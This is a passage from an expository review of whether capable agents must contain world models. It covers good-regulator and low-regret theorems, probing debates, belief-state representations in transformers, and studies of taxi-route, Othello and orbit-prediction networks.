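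The objection seems right about the word "store". Wentworth's proof shows a one-to-one correspondence between memory values and posteriors. It doesn't show that the memory contains probabilities, or that someone could recover them without knowing how the rest of the agent uses the memory. The agent's policy could contain 0.941 as a fixed number before the agent sees any data, and the observation would only have to select the label "red".

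### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem with a different notion of a model. It considers an agent and an environment that both change deterministically in discrete steps. At each step the agent's internal state determines its action, the environment responds and produces a sensor reading, and the agent updates its state. An observer chooses a "good set" of pairs of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty collection of good pairs that the two systems never leave once they start in it.

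The observer can then interpret each internal state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that the collection pairs with x. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. They must update consistently, so the new belief has to include every environment state that is compatible with the old belief, the action and the sensor reading. The new belief may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting.

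If the current pair belongs to the collection, the next pair does too, so the agent in its new internal state considers the new environment state possible. Since every pair in the collection is good, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is met. The argument also works in reverse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs of this kind to it.

A simple example is a thermostat with two states, on and off, that must keep the temperature between 19 and 22. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches on if the temperature is 20 or below, and off if it is 21 or above. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 21 or 22. From 19 or 20, one step of heating leads to 20 or 21, and the sensor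 reading then determines the correct new belief.

A second observer could interpret "on" as certainty that the temperature is 20, and "off" as certainty that it is 21. These beliefs also update consistently, because the thermostat alternates between "on" and "off" once the temperature is in this range. The same device therefore has precise beliefs under one interpretation and vague ones under another. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

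The model can also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has a single internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated the environment is. By contrast, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one change with the detective's internal state. Because the theorem covers both cases, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator must involve building a model.

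Their theorem therefore sets no minimum on an agent's internal complexity. Wentworth's theorem requires M to have at least as many values as there are distinct posteriors, but it applies only to an agent with a bottleneck and does not specify how M is organised. Wentworth regarded this work as a side project to the harder problem of finding when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment and not merely its input-output behaviour.

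Control theory has a result closer to that aim, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it as saying that a controller that regulates perfectly against a class of disturbances must embed a copy of the process that generates them. Suppose a room needs a constant but unknown amount of heat to stay at 20 degrees. A controller that heats only in proportion to the current error supplies no heat at 20 degrees, so the room settles below that. A controller that also adds up past errors can hold the room at exactly 20, because the accumulated total keeps the heating on when the current error is zero. The controller then holds a constant total that matches the room's constant heat loss. The principle supports this stronger conclusion only under strong assumptions, including perfect regulation.

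## What low regret across many tasks forces an agent to retain

Wentworth's argument that an agent must store its posterior assumes exact optimality. Real agents are not optimal on every task, so an argument about them has to show what an agent must have retained if its regret is small across a family of tasks.

### Querying an agent for a model of its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent in a world with finitely many states. They assume that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change. The agent receives a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and its policy chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives,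 and completing any one of them counts as success. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best attainable probability. Their proof covers agents that do not randomise.

Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability p on each try. An observer who can set goals for the robot, but cannot look inside it, offers two alternatives:

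- Raise the left arm, then try N times and succeed at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then try N times and succeed more than k times.

The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. There is no deadline and the robot can always return for another try, so the chance of completing each alternative depends only on p. An optimal robot picks the likelier one. As the observer raises k from 0 to N, the first alternative becomes easier, and the robot switches to it when k reaches the median number of successes, which is within 1 of Np.

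With p = 0.3 and ten tries, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The robot therefore switches at k = 3, and the observer estimates p as 3/10. The robot would switch at the same point for any p between about 0.26 and 0.35, so a finer estimate needs more tries.

An imperfect robot may choose the less likely alternative, but only if its probability is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0.5 this is 1/3, and with ten tries the switch can come anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4. In general, Chebyshev's inequality limits how far a switch point with that much probability on either side can lie from the mean. Dividing by N gives

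|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N tries has depth 2N + 1, so in terms of depth n the bound is √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.065 with 100 tries and 0.0065 with 10,000. Even with δ = 0.9, it is at most 0.014 with 10,000 tries. An agent that does badly on very long goals must therefore still encode accurate probabilities, provided it always achieves at least its guaranteed fraction of the best result.

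The bound gives little information about rare events. If p = 0.001, the chance of no success in 100 tries is 0.90, so even an optimal robot behaves on these goals as if success were impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with ten agents for each record length, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The table gives the mean error.

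| Maximum goal depth queried | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every training length and depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average regret was low. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the records. The experiment is good evidence that an observer can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

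### Why short-sighted agents escape

The result fails for an agent whose goals must all be met on the next step, because such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target. If one gripper works with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the agent uses the first, and it makes the same choice if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent put no bound on any single transition probability. Any such choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

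Longer goals reveal more about p because they can depend on the number of successes. The choice between "at most k successes" and "more than k" in N tries depends on whether p is below or above roughly k/N, so varying k lets the observer test p against different thresholds. With a single try, the only useful choice is between failure and success, and it reveals only whether p is above one half.

### Prediction as a series of bets

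*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the world, and requires only that their average regret be small. It uses tests of the kind found in predictive state representations. Each test pairs a sequence of actions with an event that the resulting observations may or may not satisfy. The agent bets "yes" or "no" on the event, the actions are then carried out, and the agent wins if it was right.

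Let p be the probability of the event after a given history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and ½. Regret here means the proportional shortfall, 1 minus the agent's chance of winning divided by the best attainable chance. If p = ½ + m, the right bet is "yes". An agent that makes the wrong bet with probability w wins with probability

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

The best attainable chance is ½ + m, so

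regret = 2mw / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

The same formula holds when p is below ½. The factor multiplying w grows with m, so whenever the margin is at least γ,

w ≤ regret / c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

For a margin of γ = 0.25, c(γ) is 2/3, and a regret of 0.02 means the agent makes the wrong bet at most 3% of the time. The bound is useless for near coin flips, because with a margin of 0.01 an agent can have the same regret and make the wrong bet half the time.

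The same reasoning applies to average regret. If average regret is 0.02 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the average probability of a wrong bet on that half is at most 0.02 / (0.5 × 2/3) = 0.06. Nayebi also requires that confident "yes" and confident "no" cases both occur with some frequency. Otherwise an agent could have low regret by always answering "yes" without distinguishing anything, much like the trivial regulators that satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem.

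In fully observed worlds, the either-or goals about the gripper are bets of this kind, and Nayebi uses them to bound the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. For γ = 0.25 and N tries, the bound is 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term of order 1/N. As N grows, this bound approaches 1.5 times the average regret, whereas the worst-case bound shrinks to zero. An average regret of 0.02 therefore allows an average error of 0.03 however long the goals are, because the agent's mistakes may fall on the bets that matter for some transition.

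### What the memory cannot merge

The memory theorem applies this inequality to two histories at once. Let the agent's memory M be any function of the history, and suppose the agent's bets depend on the history only through M. Nayebi draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so the agent can tell them apart only by memory, and then draws a test. Let q be the probability that M is the same after both histories and the event has probability at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other.

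In such a case the agent says "yes" with the same probability x after both histories. That is the wrong bet after one history and the right bet after the other, so the two probabilities of a wrong bet are x and 1 − x. Their average is ½ whatever x is, and the agent's average regret over the pair is at least c(γ)/2. Regret in all other cases is at least zero, so

average regret ≥ q × c(γ) / 2

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, average regret is at least 0.3 × 0.667 / 2 = 0.1. Conversely, an average regret of 0.01 means q is at most 0.03. The exact-optimality argument rules out such mergers entirely, while this version allows a few and gives a lower bound on the regret they cause.

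The two-test example shows which mergers low regret rules out. Suppose the display goes blank after the second test, and the agent then bets on whether a third test will be positive. The probability is 0.76 after two positives, 0.5 after one and 0.24 after none. An agent that merges "two" with "none" wins half of its bets in those cases, although it could win 76%, so its regret is 0.34. An agent that merges "two" with "one" can bet on a positive in both cases and have no regret. Its memory isn't sufficient, but even-odds bets on the third test can't detect this because the same bet is optimal in both cases.

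### Even odds and many thresholds

Adding more tests does not always help. Nayebi proves that an agent can answer every possible even-odds bet optimally while its choices leave the underlying probabilities undetermined. Suppose, for example, that a hidden switch is at 0 with some probability r above ½, and otherwise at 1. The first observation is uninformative, and every later one shows the switch, whatever the agent does, so the later record is either all zeros or all ones. The best bet on any event is "yes" if the event includes the all-zero record and "no" if it doesn't. An agent in a world with r = 0.6 therefore makes the same bets on every test as one in a world with r = 0.9.

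To recover the probability p itself, Nayebi instead has the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known probability of winning. The agent makes this choice for each of K tickets, whose winning probabilities are (k − ½)/K for k = 1 to K. The estimate of p is the share of tickets that the agent turns down in favour of betting on the event. With K = 10 and p = 0.73, an optimal agent turns down the seven tickets from 0.05 to 0.65, so the estimate is 0.7. If the agent has no regret, the error is at most 1/(2K).

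Regret adds to the error, but only at a limited rate. A wrong choice against a ticket with winning probability λ costs |p − λ|, so the cheapest way for an agent to shift the estimate is to err on the tickets closest to p. Shifting it by e costs about e²/2 on average over the tickets, which makes e² at most about twice the regret. Nayebi's exact result is

mean squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

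For ten tickets and no regret, the bound is 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05. A regret of 0.01 raises the bound to 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15, so an agent that wins 99% as often as the best possible agent may still have a rather poor grasp of the probabilities. With a single ticket at ½, the bound is 1/4 even for an agent with no regret.

This is a simple case of Blackwell's result. To make a single decision, an agent only needs to know which side of the decision's threshold its probability falls on. It has to retain the probability itself once the possible decisions have thresholds everywhere between 0 and 1.

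Even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the next state to 0 or 1. In one world the agent's action has no effect, and in another, action 1 reverses the result. Either action leads to state 1 half the time in both worlds. But if the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first world and state 0 in the second. Nayebi uses this pair to show that an agent competent at such tasks must encode the effects of its actions but need not encode what would have happened had it acted differently.

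### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the querying method of Richens and colleagues while keeping their worst-case guarantee. An agent that tosses a coin at every either-or choice succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices reveal nothing. Agents that randomise must therefore have δ below ½. With L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error after N tries is then at most

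√( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and 100 tries, this is 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that does not randomise.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the world, and even when every state looks the same to it. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires, even though it never knows where it is. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, between "at most k" and "more than k", which still depends on the true probability.

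Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took. It does fail in some worlds if the goals refer to observations, because an agent whose observations are all identical can then be optimal without knowing anything about the states. Nayebi's tests refer to observations, so they constrain only what the agent can predict about its observations, not the hidden dynamics behind them. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ in what the agent has to be good at. Cifuentes's version requires competence at goals whose completion the agent may be unable to detect.

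Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The observer can let the robot choose between the goal of one success and the goal of t failures in a row. For a gripper with p = 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343 and four have probability 0.240, so an optimal robot chooses the failures when t = 3 and the success when t = 4. Those two choices show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs of successes and failures, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n when the goals have depth of order n, and the number of goals required grows only linearly.

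### How much one goal requires

All these agents are good at many tasks. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment if the policy is optimal for just one task. The agent sees which of n states the world is in, chooses among m actions, and maximises a reward that depends on the state. Before seeing the policy, an observer considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely.

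A policy that picks one action for each state is one of mⁿ possibilities. Harwood and colleagues prove that in almost every world exactly one of them is optimal. They also prove that each is optimal in an equal share of worlds, because swapping the labels of the actions turns any world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is worth

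n × log₂ m bits

This holds for any reward that varies across states, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a long-run average or, with a minor condition, a total over a fixed number of steps.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the size used in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the policy carries 46 bits. Describing such a world takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy of an agent with one goal contains a tiny part of the description. The bits also need not determine any of these probabilities. A short-sighted agent's policy can carry all 46 bits because "the left gripper is better than the right one" is information about the world, even though it bounds neither gripper's success rate.

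The number of bits depends on what the observer knows before seeing the policy. If the observer already knew that one action was best in most states, the policy would reveal less. Harwood and colleagues restrict the result to exactly optimal agents that neither randomise nor use memory, and they leave open how the number of bits changes when an agent is only close to optimal.

### Recovering a model and locating one

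Nayebi concludes that competence forces agents to have world models and belief-like memory, but the theorems support this only in a weak sense of those terms. The memory M can be any function of the history, including the complete history. An agent that logs every observation keeps every history distinct, so it satisfies the memory theorem even if it predicts nothing. If it also bets well, it must process the log somehow, but the theorem doesn't require it to form a belief. To show that two low-regret agents have the same memory up to relabelling, Nayebi has to assume that neither memory contains more distinctions than the confident bets require. Wentworth's argument needed a minimality assumption for the same reason.

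In another corollary, Nayebi shows that when the tests fall into separate groups, a low-regret agent rarely makes harmful mergers within any group, and calls this informational modularity. But the agent doesn't need a separate module for each group, because a single undivided memory that keeps the necessary distinctions would also satisfy the inequality.

Low regret does not constrain how an agent handles distinctions that no task tests. Nayebi says this directly and describes necessity as relative to the tasks. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines the querying method when an agent lacks competence at some of the goals the method relies on. An observer can then recover a model that accounts for everything the agent does but differs from the true dynamics, and only an external check would reveal the error.

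Querying the agent also doesn't show how it stores what the observer recovers. Suppose the robot contains a table of its first move for each value of k, with the right arm for k = 0, 1 and 2 and the left arm from 3 upward. The observer would infer p = 0.3 from where the entries change. But no entry is a probability and the robot never combines the entries, so the estimate first exists as a number in the observer's calculation.

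Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. But they argue that a network's activations must also encode the model, because the policy is a function of them. That inference seems unjustified if they mean the activations during any one task. Their method combines the answers to many goals to obtain a single probability, so the activations behind one answer may contain only one comparison.

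*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) makes a related point about memory. In the earlier theorems, the agent receives its task as an input, and the observer finds the model by varying that input. If the world is also fixed and fully observed, the agent's knowledge can be built into its policy, and it can remember nothing about its past. If nobody tells the agent its task or which environment it is in, it has to infer them from experience and keep what it learns about them in memory.

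Richens and colleagues also defend inferring an agent's model from its behaviour. Their method needs no access to a network's weights, and the same procedure works for every agent that meets their assumptions. A probe trained on activations can leave it unclear whether the agent or the probe contains the model. However, querying can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner may repeatedly choose the wrong alternative, even though a probe might find the model in its activations.

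## Information in a neural network and explicit representation

Even when a probe recovers a variable from a network's activations, the network may make no use of it. Four claims about such a variable are easy to confuse:

- The information is present. Some function of the activations, however complicated, gives the variable.
- The information is accessible. A simple probe, usually a linear one, can recover the variable.
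- The network uses the information. Editing this part of the activations changes the output as a change in the variable should.
- The representation is explicit. An identifiable part of the activations stands for the variable, separately from other variables and in the same way across inputs and tasks.

Suppose two units of a network each hold an independent fair bit, and the network outputs the first one. The second bit is present and accessible, but unused. The two units also determine whether the bits differ, but no linear probe can compute this from them. If a later layer computed it and acted on the result, the network would be using information that was not linearly accessible in the two units. An agent can also use information without representing it explicitly. In an earlier example, an agent's memory held only the label "red", and its policy supplied the posterior of 0.941.

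Sufficiency depends only on whether the information is present, so if a representation T is sufficient, every one-to-one recoding of it is too, as with the encrypted state. But a recoding can prevent every linear probe from decoding a variable, and later layers that work well with T would fail if they received the recoding instead.

### Networks that keep every detail

A good image classifier can retain information that doesn't help it name the object, as Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon showed in 2018. Their network, i-RevNet, splits its activations into two halves, a and b, and each block turns the pair (a, b) into (b, a + F(b)), where F is a learned function. Whatever F is, the step can be undone by computing F(b) and subtracting it. The network is invertible up to its final classification stage, so its last hidden layer still determines every pixel of the input photograph. It classified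 ImageNet photographs about as accurately as comparable non-invertible networks.

The same network is invertible before training, when F is random, so in exact arithmetic its hidden layers are already sufficient for every question about the photograph. Training changes only the form of the information, so that a simple final stage can pick out the class.

### The probing dispute

Pimentel and colleagues made a related argument about language models in 2020. A network computes its representation R from a sentence X, so for any label Y, such as a word's part of speech,

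I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X)

Training cannot give the representation R more information about the label than the sentence already contains. If R determines the sentence, it contains just as much information about the label as the sentence does, however well the network has learned grammar. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probes measure how easily one can extract the label. They also argued that researchers who want to estimate the information should use the most accurate probe available, not a deliberately simple one.

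One can accept the inequality and still argue that ease of extraction is the quantity of interest, because the later layers of a network, like a probe, can do only a limited amount of computation. V-information measures this ease for a chosen class of probes. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed another measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. It reflects how hard the probe is to learn as well as its final accuracy.

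Another worry is that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned random labels in training, so a high score shows that the probe can memorise. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels would have a selectivity of only 4 points. In ELMo, a 2018 language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

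A probe can also fail because it is trained to predict the wrong variable. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from Othello and probed it for the board position. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes did well at predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the two differ only in format. Sevetlidis adds that a probe may also fail because it had too few examples or trained badly.

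A probe's accuracy and selectivity do not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Researchers test this by editing the activations and observing the output. When they changed the Othello network's activations to encode a different board, its predicted moves shifted toward those that were legal on the new board. Such tests also need controls, because an edit may change several variables at once or produce activations that never occur in normal operation.

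### The bottleneck in recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network carries a hidden state h from step to step and updates it with each new input x:

h at step t = f(h at step t − 1, x at step t)

The past can affect later outputs only through h, so h is the memory M in Wentworth's and Nayebi's theorems. If the network predicts all later inputs as well as possible, h must keep all the past information that helps predict them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trace this result to Shalizi and Crutchfield and note that its implication for transformers is much less obvious.

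A transformer can reread everything in its context window. At each position, every layer adds to a vector called the residual stream. Each layer can also draw on the vectors that the layer below produced at earlier positions. Information from earlier tokens therefore reaches later positions through a collection of vectors that starts from the tokens themselves and grows with the context. If the memory is this whole collection, the theorems hold trivially, as they do for an agent that logs every observation. The theorems constrain the last layer's vector even less, because no later position has access to it.

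The usual training objective, log loss on the next token (a word or word fragment in text), doesn't add a bottleneck. Because log loss is strictly proper, achieving the lowest expected loss requires the correct distribution for the next token at every position, and nothing about later tokens.

An example from Shai and colleagues shows the difference. A process repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts.

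| Tokens so far | Next in the cycle | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 or the random bit, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | The random bit | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/4 |

An optimal recurrent network must represent these three cases differently, because it will need the distinction one step later. A transformer could have the same final vector in all three and still distinguish them at the next position by using the earlier tokens again.

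### Belief states in small transformers

Trained transformers often represent more than the theory requires. Shai and colleagues began with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, one belonging to each state. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. It then emits its new state's token with probability 0.85 and otherwise emits one of the other two. If the tokens are A, B and C, an observer who sees one A assigns probability 0.85 to A's state. A second A raises this probability to 0.975, while a B lowers it to 0.36 and makes B's state the most likely, at 0.59. Each history of tokens gives a belief about the three states that can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and these points form a fractal.

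The network was a transformer with four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. It was trained only to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream to the three true probabilities. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the data did about as well on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression mapped every history to the centre of the triangle.

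But in Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so log loss requires this information. A second process tests whether networks keep more than log loss requires. It emits two random bits, then a bit that shows whether they differ, and repeats. An observer can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between these beliefs in the network matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains. Distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31.

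This fit required the activations of all layers together. The last layer alone gave a poor fit, and the theory allows the network to merge beliefs there. A regression on all layers has several times as many coordinates, so a good fit is weaker evidence than one within a single layer. Linear accessibility also results from training rather than from a requirement of the task. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

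In follow-up work in 2025, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that attention, the mechanism that combines information across positions in a transformer, carries out an approximate Bayesian update in parallel, and later layers refine it. Also in 2025, Riechers, Elliott and Shai found that networks can represent beliefs even for processes that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate. The coordinates of these beliefs are not probabilities of hidden states, much as a predictive state representation needs no hidden states.

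The strongest evidence for explicit representation comes from processes with several parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes, each with three hidden states, and gave each combination of outputs a single token, so none of the 432 tokens was labelled with its parts. Representing beliefs about all combinations of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs would take 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, and the directions for different processes were nearly perpendicular to each other.

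The transformer tended toward this factored arrangement even when the arrangement lost information. Replacing 20% of the tokens with random ones makes the five beliefs depend on each other, but the activations stayed close to the factored form. With more noise, networks still reached that form early in training, then slowly added dimensions. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly. In these processes, each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token distribution, so the experiment concerns only how networks represent the information that log loss requires.

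### Belief states in language models

Similar structure appears in language models that were not trained on such processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes in four families, 30 of them designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 positions recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

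In two of the four families, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. The result varied in a third family, and the comparison is impossible in the fourth, Mess3. But part of the fit comes from a record of recent letters. When each letter was independent of the others, probes could still recover the beliefs that a short run of letters would imply, often with a surprisingly high R². The models' predictions were also less impressive than the probe results. In a typical process, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

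Balcells and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the encoded belief. They replaced the belief-encoding part of the activations at the last ten positions with values for a different history. In the later layers, this moved the output toward the prediction that the new belief implies, often with about the same accuracy as the unedited model. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. Edits in early layers had less effect, apparently because later layers restored the original values.

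These results show only that the models use the part of the belief that determines the next letter. Editing the belief may also change the next-letter probabilities, and that change alone could explain the effect. A further test edited the belief without changing those probabilities, and later layers carried the edit forward. It is still unknown whether the information beyond the next-letter probabilities affects predictions of later letters.

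Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, moved the test closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote text while one of eight fixed vectors, added to its activations, slightly altered its word choice. The active vector changed with probability 0.05 per token, always to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. A linear probe recovered the belief about the active vector with an R² of 0.49 and identified the vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with access to the first model.

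Most of this fit did not depend on the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the vector could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The networks differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight vectors' average activations. Jerpelea fitted a circle to these averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best in the first network but did not stand out in the second.

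### Accurate predictions and incoherent maps

Other experiments have found networks that predict well but behave as if they had no coherent model of their environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) first explain why legal next moves are weak evidence of such a model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling most positions apart takes longer sequences of moves.

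"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, then applied two tests. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different situations and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are possible in one but not the other.

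| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noise | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probe results also bear on the earlier dispute, because training raised the probe's accuracy from 0.10 to at least 0.91 even though the trained and untrained networks receive the same directions. But the trained networks were fragile. When random detours replaced 10% of the turns, only 8% of the shortest-path network's routes remained valid. The random-walk network performed well in that test, but only 51% of its routes were valid when detours replaced 75% of its turns with the ones it ranked lowest. Language models available in 2024 showed a similar gap on seating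 puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression, and the best compression score among eight models was 0.53.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the encoded position to put the taxi next to its destination, and the network's next turn then completed the trip. This worked in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though success in a single scene is a lenient standard.

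The network failed on 94 of the 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, yet its activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair. The errors came later, on long rides far from the destination. The network stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping directions, with 90% of the variation in 244 dimensions. On these long rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and signals for other intersections make illegal turns more likely. Removing this interference eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type of failure.

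The two studies are compatible, because a network can have an accurate map and use it but still navigate unreliably. However, Beckmann and colleagues trace in detail only the failures of the random-walk network, and their explanation may not hold for the networks trained on shortest paths, which scored much lower.

Training transformers to predict further ahead may help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the taxi task when a transformer learns to predict several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal vector as well as the next token, which resembles the condition that an information state must predict its successor.

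### Which variables a predictor represents

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks generalise from a few examples as a world model would. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas was Newton's law of gravitation.

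They also gave networks small datasets that assigned a random label to each state, and measured how consistently the networks treated sequences ending in the same state. For an agent moving along a line of five positions, an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and a transformer scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect. All the recurrent and state-space networks, which carry a fixed-size memory forward, did better than the transformer. This would be expected if limited memory makes a network more likely to merge equivalent histories, but the transformer scored highest on Othello.

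The mistakes follow a pattern that next-token loss would allow. When a network reconstructed an Othello board incorrectly, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the true one. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this similarity is useful because when the network mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal.

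*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated initial codes, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned codes with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With a context of 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the shape.

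In exact data, two successive positions are enough to work out both the force and the orbit, so the information is present with either context length. The context length changed which variable was easy to extract. The longer context gave better predictions, so a model can predict orbits accurately without representing force precisely.

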